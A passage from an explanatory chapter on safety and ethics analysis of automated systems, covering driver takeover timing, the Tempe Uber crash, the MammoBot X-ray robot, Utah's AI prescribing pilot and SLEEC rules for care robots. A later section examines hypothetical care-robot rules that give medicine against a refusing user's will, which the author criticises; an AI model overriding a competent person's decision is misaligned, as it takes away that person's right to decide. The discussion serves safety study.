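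In a *handover during operation*, control of a task passes between a person and a system while the task is under way, as when a self-driving car asks its driver to take the wheel. In an *unnoticed change of mode*, the system starts or stops doing something and the person relying on it doesn't realise. The child who could not tell whether her parents were listening through RoboTed faced this hazard. A *planned increase in autonomy* is a decision made in advance to let a system act without an approval it used to need. EHAZOP's AUTONOMY prompt covers only one part of this, the case where a robot decides more than its user expects.

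| Transfer | Danger when every part works | Component failure in the same system |
|---|---|---|
| Handover during operation | The car sounds its alarm on time, but the driver needs longer to respond | The alarm is broken |
| Unnoticed change of mode | Automatic steering switches off, as designed, when the driver nudges the wheel, and he goes on reading | The steering motor seizes |
| Planned increase in autonomy | Software prescribes as well as it did in its trial, but for patients unlike those in the trial | A fault swaps two patients' records |

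The problems in the two columns need different remedies, since a new alarm would not help a driver who is slow to react. Hawkins lists failures of interaction between a vehicle and its driver as a separate source of hazards, and notes that analysts often focus on broken components.

### A driver handover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway towards roadworks that it cannot handle. An STPA team might name two hazards: nobody able to respond is controlling the car (H-1), and the car and the driver steer against each other (H-2). Both the car and the driver give commands during a handover, so the team has to examine both:

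| Type of unsafe control action | The car's demand that the driver take over | The driver's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car does not recognise the roadworks and gives no warning (H-1) | The driver is asleep (H-1) |
| Given when it should not be | The car demands a takeover halfway through swerving round debris (H-1, H-2) | The driver knocks the wheel while reaching for a bottle, and switches the system off (H-1) |
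| Too early, too late or out of order | The demand comes three seconds before the roadworks (H-1) | The driver steers before looking at the road (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car stops asking at the first touch on the wheel (H-1) | The driver lets go again, thinking that the car has resumed (H-1) |

A driver who touches the wheel may not have seen the roadworks. One constraint would therefore be that *the car must keep steering until the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road*. An accidental knock on the wheel could switch the car to manual control without the driver noticing, so the car also needs to show clearly who is driving.

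### How far ten seconds goes

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds. At a firm deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. To stop within the 300 metres, the driver must therefore start braking within the first 210 metres, which leaves seven seconds to work out what is happening.

| Driver starts braking after | Distance left to the roadworks | Result |
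|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 180 metres | Car stops 90 metres short |
| 7 seconds | 90 metres | Car stops just in time |
| 8 seconds | 60 metres | Car reaches the roadworks at 62 km/h |
| 10 seconds | None | Car reaches the roadworks at 108 km/h |

With a three-second warning, the driver would have 90 metres and would need to brake instantly.

International rules for this kind of car also use ten seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. If the driver ignores a demand to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. It normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to stop. When it issues the demand, the car must also shut off any on-board display the driver is using for something else, but this doesn't prevent the driver from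 using a handheld phone.

Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). At that speed the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, but it needs the last 130 metres to stop, so the driver has 6.4 seconds to start braking instead of seven.

Drivers can take many seconds to resume control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people use a driving simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those busy with another task tended to be slower. At that speed, a car would travel more than 750 metres in 26 seconds. Some people may have taken their time because the requests were not urgent. They would probably react faster in an emergency, but they might still take the wheel before they knew what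 was ahead.

A ten-second warning can be unsafe even if the average driver takes over quickly, because the danger comes from the slowest drivers. The rule protects them by requiring the car to stop by itself if they do not take over in time, but this is safe only if there is somewhere to stop, since a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 warned its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash using 48 official, company and press documents. The distances in this timeline assume a constant 39 mph, the car's speed at impact:

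| Time | Distance to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | About 98 metres | The software detects something ahead |
| 1.5 seconds before | 26 metres | It treats Herzberg as a stationary object and slightly adjusts its path |
| 1.2 seconds before | 21 metres | It registers an emergency, but waits one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 seconds before | 3.5 metres | The wait ends and an alarm sounds; the software does not make an emergency stop |
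| 0.7 seconds after | | The operator brakes |

The one-second wait used up most of the room for braking. Braking at 7 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, a car needs about 22 metres to stop from 39 mph. If the software had braked hard 21 metres away, and the brakes had acted at once, the car would have been moving slowly when it reached her. It might have missed her, since police calculated that she needed to walk only another 64 centimetres to be out of its path.

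Uber had made several decisions that left hazard detection to the operator. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was active, though that system would probably have prevented a fatal collision. Its engineers also kept the software from making an emergency stop once a crash was imminent, because they wanted less sudden braking and assumed the operator would step in. In October 2017 the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

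The remaining operator had to watch both the road and the software, on shifts of around eight hours. The car could not alert her that the software had registered an emergency and was waiting. Macrae calls this "invisible automation". A camera faced the operators, but nobody routinely checked whether they were paying attention. This operator looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show.

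An FMEA team could have recorded "operator fails to brake" as a single failure and recommended better training. An STPA team would also have asked what information the operator had and why so much depended on her. In Tempe, the safeguards against the software's mistakes depended on one person's attention, just as Buncefield's alarms shared one gauge. Macrae calls this a "vigilance dependency". He also identifies "presumptive reliability", the belief that people can monitor automation for long periods with little support.

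Macrae built these categories from a single accident and describes them as provisional. Some of his evidence about Uber's culture comes from press reports, but his accounts of the timeline and the disabled braking come from the official investigation.

### A robot that holds the patient

Stefanakos and colleagues examined a physical handover in their analysis of MammoBot, a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Staff help the patient into position but cannot hold her during the X-ray because of the radiation, so the robot's arms take over and later return her to the staff's care.

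The researchers drew the procedure as a diagram, marking each step as automated, manual or partly automated. They then applied SHARD, which has five guide words, to each step:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OMISSION | The robot does not do something when required | The patient says "stop" and the arms keep moving |
| COMMISSION | It does something that nobody called for | The arms release her while she still depends on them |
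| EARLY | It acts too soon | The X-ray starts before she and the arms are still |
| LATE | It acts too late | The arms go on moving for a time after a fault |
| VALUE | It uses the wrong data or amount | The arms push too hard |

The STPA covered only what people might do wrong. It identified 35 unsafe control actions by the radiographer or the patient, 19 of them rated as high hazards. The radiographer's errors mostly involved timing, attention or too much trust in the robot. The patient's were more often due to discomfort, unexpected movement or difficulty communicating.

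Two of the hazards show how the analysis changed the design:

- **The radiographer triggers the X-ray too soon.** If she is in a hurry and the patient is still moving, the image may blur and the patient may need a second dose of radiation. The new requirement locks the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.
- **The robot plans a movement from an unstable posture.** The radiographer trusts the robot's reading of the patient's position and accepts it before she has settled. The robot must now wait for a minimum time after any change of posture, and show when a reading is still provisional.

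Another requirement addresses unnoticed mode changes. At every stage, the display must show whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to move to the next one.

Mistimed actions and misread system states stood out more than broken parts, partly because of the methods used. The STPA left out technical faults, and two of SHARD's five guide words are about timing. But the SHARD analysis also looked for faults, such as failed sensors and wrong calibration, and timing problems were still prominent in the steps where patient, radiographer and robot had to coordinate.

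The new requirements could also create hazards. After a fault, the arms must move to a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" before anyone steps in. But the SHARD table lists releasing a patient who still depends on the arms as a high hazard, because she could lose her balance. The safety of soft arms depends on whether someone else is holding her, so the team should analyse that handover too. Every extra check before an X-ray also makes her hold a tiring position for longer. The researchers worked from a model of the procedure and expert advice, and they say the requirements still need testing with users.

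### Letting an AI prescribe without approval

In October 2026 a one-year pilot began in Utah in which software from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how a doctor's control loosens in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. The software then issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
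3. Finally, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

ASCO AI in Oncology puts the second stage at 500 patients, while Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says the stage ends with the 500th patient, which would mean it covers 400. The stakes are fairly low because the software treats only adults, does not handle severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

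Suppose the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 patients. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The result is much weaker for small groups. The software works partly from photographs of the face, so patients with dark skin are an obvious group to check. If only five of the 100 patients belong to that group, (1 − *p*)⁵ does not drop to 5% until *p* reaches about 45%. Even with no errors on record, the software could be getting nearly half of that group's prescriptions wrong.

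| Patients with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible overall | Highest rate for a group that makes up 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 45% (5 patients) |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10% (30 patients) |

The extra 500 patients improve the estimate, but by the time a doctor reviews their cases, they may already have their treatment.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. If doctors disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreement in 100 patients would be under 2%, so someone has to decide which disagreements count as errors and how many are too many. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a doctor who sees the software's choice first may go along with it.

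In the last stage, the number of unnoticed errors depends on the size of the sample that doctors review. If they reviewed one prescription in ten (an invented figure), on average about ten wrong ones would go out for each wrong one they reviewed. As in tests of a pedestrian detector, the sample should deliberately include more people from small groups.

A team could also apply STPA to the decision to loosen control. The state might give permission too early, or for patients the first stage hardly covered. Permission might last too long, for example if the company updated the model and the old results no longer applied. Counting patients would not prevent any of these problems. A safer rule would set a maximum error rate for each group and require advance approval again after a serious error or a major update.

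The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds the company to a safety protocol, which the parties can change only in writing, and says the state is not endorsing the technology. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the software needs federal approval as a medical device.

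### Responsibility without control

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors in Arizona decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

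But Uber, her employer, had made a fatal lapse more likely. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out four conditions for supervision, and she met the one about power because she had a brake pedal. But the car did not signal when to brake, and few people could stay alert through a whole shift watching a car drive itself. Under the definition of ethical risk that Douglas and colleagues propose, Uber had responsibilities to her as well as to pedestrians. The company decided to remove the second operator to save money, which left the people in and around the car to bear the risk.

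Other supervisors have even less chance to prevent harm. A driver with three seconds' warning cannot stop in time, and a doctor who reviews a prescription the next day cannot prevent the patient from receiving it. A team could record this as a separate hazard: "someone is responsible for a task that people in that position cannot reliably do". The team could test for it by giving ordinary users unannounced handovers and counting how many respond in time. If too many fail, the designers should change the task or the company should formally take responsibility for it.

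The Utah agreement partly does this. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the software and forbids it from using the terms patients accept to exclude its liability for harm caused by the software's outputs. This protects patients more clearly than it protects the doctors who review the prescriptions.

Supervisors may pay less attention if they expect no blame, but fear of blame also discourages people from reporting that a task is too hard. According to press reports that Macrae cites, some Uber staff were afraid to raise safety concerns, and operators had no authority to halt testing. Macrae points to aviation, which keeps learning from incidents separate from deciding liability, so that nobody can use safety reports to punish the people who made them. Under such a system, an operator who could not stay alert could say so before anyone was hurt, and one who watched television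 at work could still face discipline.

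## Conflicts between safety and ethical requirements

A safeguard against one hazard can create another. If a care robot films a resident so it can call for help when she falls, it also films her getting dressed. Better engineering can resolve some conflicts between safety and ethical requirements, but others remain no matter how well the robot works.

### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example | Possible remedy |
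|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | One rule requires a call for help within two minutes, and another forbids any call for four | Rewrite a rule |
| Competition for time | A robot finishes a cooking task before it responds to a fall | Let the emergency interrupt the task |
| Performance trade-off | Thermal sensors protect a patient's privacy but may show her posture less clearly | Improve the component, or accept some loss |
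| Disagreement over values | A man refuses medicine that his doctor thinks he needs | People have to decide |

Contradictory rules leave a robot with no permitted action, however fast or accurate it is. When requirements only compete for time, the robot could meet both but does things in the wrong order. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti et al., 2026) gives an example based on ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. In a hypothetical version of its design, the robot finishes its current task before responding to anything else. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. It carries on for three minutes, then takes another two to get her agreement and make the call, so it misses a four-minute limit.

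Stefanakos and colleagues chose thermal sensors over ordinary cameras for MammoBot to protect patients' privacy, but this choice may reduce performance. The robot infers a patient's posture from her body heat, and force sensors at the wrists of its arms help it adjust how firmly it holds her. Thermal images usually contain less detail than photographs, but the researchers do not report comparing the two, so the effect on safety, if any, is unknown. The team should test whether the thermal sensors track posture accurately enough for the robot to support patients safely. If they do, cameras would intrude on privacy for little benefit.

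A detection threshold can help one group at another's expense. The invented oximeter used earlier to illustrate bias reads slightly too high on darker skin and slightly too low on lighter skin. Suppose a health service now tells patients to seek help at a reading of 95.5% or lower instead of 94%:

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patient (true level 92%) gets false reassurance, old threshold | 27% | 8% |
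| Same patient, new threshold | 8% | 2% |
| Healthy patient (true level 96%) gets a false alarm, old threshold | 8% | 27% |
| Same patient, new threshold | 27% | 55% |

The new threshold prevents most false reassurance of ill patients with darker skin, but it leads over half of these healthy patients with lighter skin to seek help they don't need. An oximeter that read all skin tones equally well would remove the difference between the groups, but the health service would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more seriously ill patient, which is partly a question of values.

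People can still disagree about values when they all accept the same facts and the robot makes no mistakes. A patient who refuses his medicine may understand the danger as well as his doctor does but care more about other things.

### How SLEEC rules work

Ethical principles such as "respect privacy" are too vague for a computer to check against a safety rule. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a way to turn them into SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements. Lawyers and ethicists can read and write these rules, and software can check them. The rules depend on four words:

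- **When** introduces the event that triggers the rule.
- **Then** introduces the required response.
- **Within** sets a time limit.
- **Unless** introduces an exception, which can have a response of its own.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse an example from a nursing home. When a resident asks a robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it leaves them shut and explains why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them.

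When more than one exception applies, the last one takes priority. If the writers swapped the two exceptions, the robot would refuse to open the curtains for a resident who was both undressed and highly distressed. Whoever orders the exceptions therefore decides whether her privacy or her distress matters more.

A SLEEC rule can also leave the robot's response undefined if it uses "unless" without stating what to do when the exception holds. In that case the rule just stops applying. Similarly, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not mean that she stays away if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. If the writers want the robot to keep the curtains shut when the exception holds, they have to include that response in the rule.

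Designers also have to define "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) combines a resident's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into a distress score between 0 and 1. If she is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only when the score exceeds 0.6. This threshold sets how much distress outweighs her privacy, but Assadi and Inverardi chose it because it is where "high" distress overtakes "medium" in their model. They did not ask residents how they would weigh distress against privacy. A fever could also raise the score of a calm resident.

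### How tools find contradictions

Calinescu and colleagues describe two complementary tools. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a language for timed processes. A second program then explores the possible sequences of events to look for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. Its output is hard for non-engineers to follow, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to explain it.

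LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set of rules at once. It turns them into logical formulas and searches for a situation in which a rule applies but obeying it would break another. It then proves that no behaviour in that situation could satisfy every rule. The user sees a timeline of the situation, with the clashing clauses highlighted. The tool can also check whether the rules prevent harmful behaviour and still allow useful behaviour, but people have to supply the lists of both.

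In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including a hospital triage system, a driver-attention monitor and ALMI. Although the rules' writers had already reviewed them by hand, the tool found 20 conflicts, three of them in ALMI's rules, and took less than a minute per system. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions considered had particular values, which helps explain why the reviewers missed them.

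The rule-writers co-authored the study, although they did not build the tool. They found its diagnoses clear but wanted more help resolving the conflicts.

### A fall followed by a fire

Calinescu and colleagues work through two of ALMI's rules:

- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when someone is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

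Suppose a woman falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so the robot must not call until minute 4 has passed. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *t*, the robot must call between *t* and *t* + 2. If *t* + 2 is no later than 4, the robot has no permitted time to call. The rules therefore contradict each other whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall.

If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until the ban ends and calling before minute 5. The rules are then consistent, but the robot delays the call for a minute while the house may be on fire.

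A fire that starts before the fall can also create a conflict. If the alarm sounds one minute before she falls and the robot has not yet called, the ban covers the one minute it has left to call. The robot would avoid this by calling as soon as it heard the alarm.

The paper's prose gives different figures from its table of rules. It describes a three-minute ban, and a conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But with a three-minute ban, the rules would conflict only if the alarm sounded in the first minute. After a later alarm, the robot could wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

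The fall rule has another fault, unrelated to fire. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so the robot treats her as if she had refused. For four minutes, the robot must not call for help, and no rule requires it to call afterwards. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect this fault if someone has listed "call for help when a fallen person does not respond" as something the robot must be able to do.

### Testing the repair

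Calinescu and colleagues repair the fall rule in two ways. They shorten the ban to one minute, and they apply it only if the person is responsive. The table compares this repair with an alternative that keeps the four-minute ban for responsive people but lifts it when a smoke alarm sounds:

| Situation | Original rule | Published repair | Four-minute ban with a fire exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses; no fire | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute | No call for 4 minutes |
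| She refuses; alarm 30 seconds after the fall | Contradiction | Robot waits 30 seconds, then has 90 seconds to call | Robot can call at once |
| She refuses; alarm 3 minutes after the fall | Robot waits another minute | Robot can call at once | Robot can call at once |
| She is unconscious; no fire | No call for 4 minutes, and none required later | Robot must call within 4 minutes | Robot must call within 4 minutes |

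The published repair removes the contradiction because the robot always has at least a minute left to call after the ban ends. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no fire. If a woman slips, feels fine and does not want an ambulance, the rule protects her refusal for only one minute. After that, the robot is allowed to call one against her wishes, though it is not required to.

An exception for fire would leave her refusal in force. Calinescu and colleagues include one in their explanation of how the robot would apply the rules, where a smoke alarm overrides the ban. With that exception, nobody needs to shorten the ban. The robot would have to keep listening for the alarm, because checking for smoke only when she falls would miss a fire that started a minute later. Their explanation also omits the check for responsiveness, so a programmer who followed it literally would again ban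 the robot from calling for help when someone is unconscious.

The check can go wrong. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned component to detect a response. A deaf woman might not answer, and the robot would call an ambulance she did not want. If the robot mistook a voice on the television for an answer, it might leave an unconscious woman on the floor. The second mistake is far worse, so designers should make the check err towards calling an ambulance.

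### A patient who withdraws consent

Some conflicts involve a technical limit as well as two sets of rules. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) studied a network of body sensors that tracks a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The patient can change her consent from full to partial tracking. One rule then forbids the system from tracking her outdoors, but another requires it to continue outdoor tracking that has already started. If she changes her consent during a walk, the system cannot obey both rules.

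After LEGOS-SLEEC found the conflict, two requirements specialists and the system's engineer met to resolve it. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the rule against outdoor tracking.

This settles the contradiction largely in favour of monitoring, because the patient asked for less tracking and anonymity only limits who can connect the results to her. Anonymity may also defeat the purpose of the system. Someone must be able to trace an emergency reading back to her to send help, and data that can be traced to her are not truly anonymous.

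No patient took part in the meeting. A patient might have asked why the designers built sensors that she could not safely switch off. The group treated that limit as fixed, but a team early in design could treat it as a fault and correct it. The study is preliminary and covers a single negotiation, so it shows that the tool can start such a discussion, but not that the discussion will reach a fair result.

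### Enforcing rules while a robot works

A consistent set of rules protects people only if the robot follows it. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors a robot's situation, works out which rules apply and overrides the robot's planned tasks when necessary. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to their diet in a rehabilitation centre.

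The robot has nine rules. In 750 simulated situations, the program always chose the response the rules prescribed, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The time needed to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but De Sanctis and colleagues expect it to stay short for rule sets of realistic size.

These tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. The researchers supplied each situation directly to the program, so the results do not cover mistakes in perception, such as failing to notice that a patient is in pain. Four academics reviewed the rules, but no patients or nurses did. The version on the real robot cannot yet handle time limits, which ALMI's rules depend on.

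This design lets staff change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. The centre could add the patient's own preferences, for example, but each change could introduce a new contradiction and would need checking.

### Asking the user

One of the rehabilitation robot's rules covers a patient who wants to exercise in private. The robot normally closes the door for her, but if the room is too warm, it asks whether it may leave the door open. If she agrees, the session begins. If she refuses, the robot closes the door, alerts a nurse, and does not start the session.

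This rule gives the patient a choice without letting her exercise in dangerous heat. She can give up some privacy or miss the session, and the nurse may find a third option, such as a cooler room. Asking her works here because the danger is not immediate and she can answer. ALMI could not ask a woman what she wanted once she was unconscious, but the robot's operators could ask her beforehand how it should respond if she fell and refused help.

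A system could also predict her answer. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) tested this on conflicts over sharing someone's location, using a model that chose the commitment that best supported the user's values. In a study of 396 people, information about values improved the model's predictions of how they wanted such conflicts resolved. A wrong prediction about an emergency call could do much more harm than one about location sharing, so it seems safer to use predictions only when the user cannot answer and has left no instructions.

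### Does safety always come first?

Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard ethics" from "soft ethics". Hard ethics covers non-negotiable constraints, such as safety and certification. Soft ethics covers values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, whose requirements can vary with circumstances within set limits. On this view, a system may adapt how it protects a patient's privacy but may not compromise the patient's safety.

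One good reason for this view is that death and many injuries are irreversible, whereas a robot that intrudes too much can stop doing so later. A fixed limit is also easier to test than one that changes with each user. Finally, if software could trade safety against other values while running, a series of small compromises could add up to a serious danger that nobody had approved.

The main objection is that competent people may refuse protection. In England, for example, an adult with the mental capacity to decide can refuse even life-saving treatment. A robot that treated the patient's safety as an absolute constraint would take away a right that her doctor must respect.

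Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, explore this problem with a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses medicine. Their rules depend on what the medicine is for:

| Medicine | Robot's response to a refusal |
|---|---|
| Critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
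| Critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Accepts the refusal and counts it |
| Not critical, after ten refusals in a row | Calls support |

The rules account for how much harm a refusal could do, but not for whether the user understands what he is refusing. Townsend and colleagues accept that a real case might require assessing his cognitive state. They also say that preventing harm cannot always take priority over autonomy, because the harm may be minor and the violation of autonomy serious. They had not yet consulted patients or carers about the rules.

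The rule for critical and urgent medicine goes too far when a man has the capacity to decide. Calling a nurse gives him a chance to reconsider, but giving him the medicine against his will overrides his decision. If his capacity is in doubt, calling is still better, since a person can assess him and a robot probably cannot. Responsiveness alone does not show capacity. A woman with a head injury may answer ALMI's question and refuse help while too confused to understand the danger.

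Who bears the risk also matters. A woman who refuses help after a fall mainly endangers herself, but a fire in her flat endangers neighbours who have not consented to the risk. ALMI can therefore override her refusal when the smoke alarm sounds, even if safety does not always take priority over autonomy.

"Safety first" is also ambiguous. It could mean reducing risk as far as possible, which would justify a camera in every bathroom, or keeping risk below a tolerable limit and then weighing other values. The second meaning fits how engineers normally use "safe", and it would allow MammoBot's designers to choose thermal sensors even if ordinary cameras were slightly more accurate. A fixed limit is easiest to defend for risks to other people. A user should be able to accept more danger if it falls only on her and she understands it.

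Overriding refusals can also make people less safe. A resident who knows that the robot will call an ambulance whatever she says may switch it off or hide a fall from it. A team that records "the robot ignores a refusal" as a hazard should therefore look for physical consequences too.

### What formal checking cannot settle

A conflict checker can prove that two rules contradict each other, but it cannot determine which should take priority. Deleting ALMI's ban on calls would remove the contradiction but ignore a woman's refusal. Deleting the smoke rule would also remove it, but could leave her in a burning house. A checker that looked only for contradictions would accept either change. The users have to decide whether to add "call for help in a fire" to the list of behaviour that the rules must allow.

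Feng and colleagues encountered this limit when LEGOS-SLEEC found possible gaps in the rules. The rule-writers had to discuss, for instance, whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that tracked their health. A proof could not settle this question, because one person could consider that ability a safety hazard and another a safeguard for autonomy.

Rules can also be consistent but differ from what their writers intended. In the written description, Townsend and colleagues' robot waits two hours before giving a critical medicine of moderate or low urgency. The coded rule requires it to act *within* two hours, so it could act at once. The code also applies this longer limit only to medicines of low urgency, so a man who refused one of moderate urgency would get it within a minute. Neither version contradicts itself, so the differences can be found only by comparing the two.

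Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They want better methods for people to negotiate which values take priority, and clear criteria for when a set of rules is good enough. They would cancel the robot if the people involved could not agree on the requirements, and would regard that as a positive outcome.

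## Which remaining risks are acceptable, and who decides

Once the safeguards are in place, someone has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. British safety law has had a test for this since the 1940s, but it was designed for injuries, and only parts of it work for ethical harm.

### The British test

British employers generally have to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, takes its definition from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Employers may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

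The decision can involve four steps:

1. Check whether the risk is too high to allow at all. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, suggests limits for the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.
2. Compare the safeguards with recognised good practice. This settles most cases.
3. If good practice does not settle the matter, for example because the technology is new, estimate how much risk a further safeguard would remove.
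4. Adopt that safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate.

Suppose the self-driving factory vehicle exposes one worker to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, and a scanner that lasts ten years would cut this to 1 in 100,000. On average the scanner would prevent 10 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0009 deaths. If the analyst values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1,800. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the factory would reject a scanner that cost £3,000. Under ALARP it would probably have to buy one, because a cost 1.7 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The factory could much more easily justify refusing a scanner that cost £100,000, about 56 times the benefit. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but expects employers to spend more relative to the benefit when the risk is larger.

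### Applying the steps to ethical harm

Upper limits on acceptable risk carry over best to harms that are hard to measure. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that the classes "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" can apply even to risks that nobody can quantify. A care home can therefore rule out secret filming in bedrooms without estimating how much distress it would cause.

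Good practice is scarcer. HSE establishes it through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. BS 8611 might eventually serve as good practice for robots. But HSE cautions that a strict standard does not become "reasonably practicable" just because a few organisations adopt it, so other robot makers would not have to match a stricter standard just because one careful maker had adopted it.

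A team can estimate some ethical risks from tests, such as the risk that an oximeter misses low oxygen in patients with dark skin, but can only guess at others, such as the risk that a companion robot erodes its user's confidence.

The last step assumes that an employer pays to protect someone else. In ethical conflicts, a protective measure may also harm the person it protects. Removing a care robot's camera, for example, protects a resident's privacy but may delay help after a fall. ALARP's bias towards protection does not help here, because both options protect her from something. The burden of proof still carries over, so a developer who wants to leave an ethical hazard in place should have to justify it, instead of waiting for critics to prove harm.

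### Can all harms go on one scale?

HSE compares weighing risk against cost to comparing apples and pears. In a formal cost-benefit analysis, analysts solve this by converting both to money.

Comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit can give the wrong answer when the harm violates someone's rights. Suppose a company's robots film 1,000 residents without their consent, and a survey values the intrusion at £5 per resident. A privacy safeguard costing £500,000 would then cost 100 times its benefit, and the company could argue that it may keep filming. But the residents have a right to refuse, even if the survey puts a low value on the intrusion.

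Teams can often manage without a common scale. They can first rule out designs that violate rights, then choose a design that is better for privacy and no worse for safety. When each design is better in one respect, they must use judgement, as Broccia and colleagues' analysts do when they rate unfairness in words. HSE also allows qualitative comparisons and treats cost-benefit analysis as only one of several considerations. The premise that all harms fit on one scale is therefore false, but most of the ALARP test does not depend on it.

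### Can benefits to some offset risks to others?

A safety measure can shift danger onto other people. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on hazardous installations, offsets the added risk against the measure's benefits. Adding up deaths in this way can hide who bears the risk, as these invented yearly figures for a city's self-driving taxis show:

| Deaths a year | Before the taxis | With the taxis |
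|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 8 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

The taxis save four lives a year overall, but twice as many pedestrians die. A pedestrian who never uses a taxi could reasonably object. The objection is usually weaker in medicine, where the patient who bears a treatment's risk may also benefit from it.

Some offsets should be allowed. A new hospital brings ambulance traffic to its neighbours' street, but few people would refuse to build it for that reason. The neighbours may need the hospital themselves, and the city can slow the traffic. Offsetting is easier to defend when everyone who bears a risk also gets some benefit and the developers have tried to reduce the risk for those who bear most of it.

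### May experts decide for the people affected?

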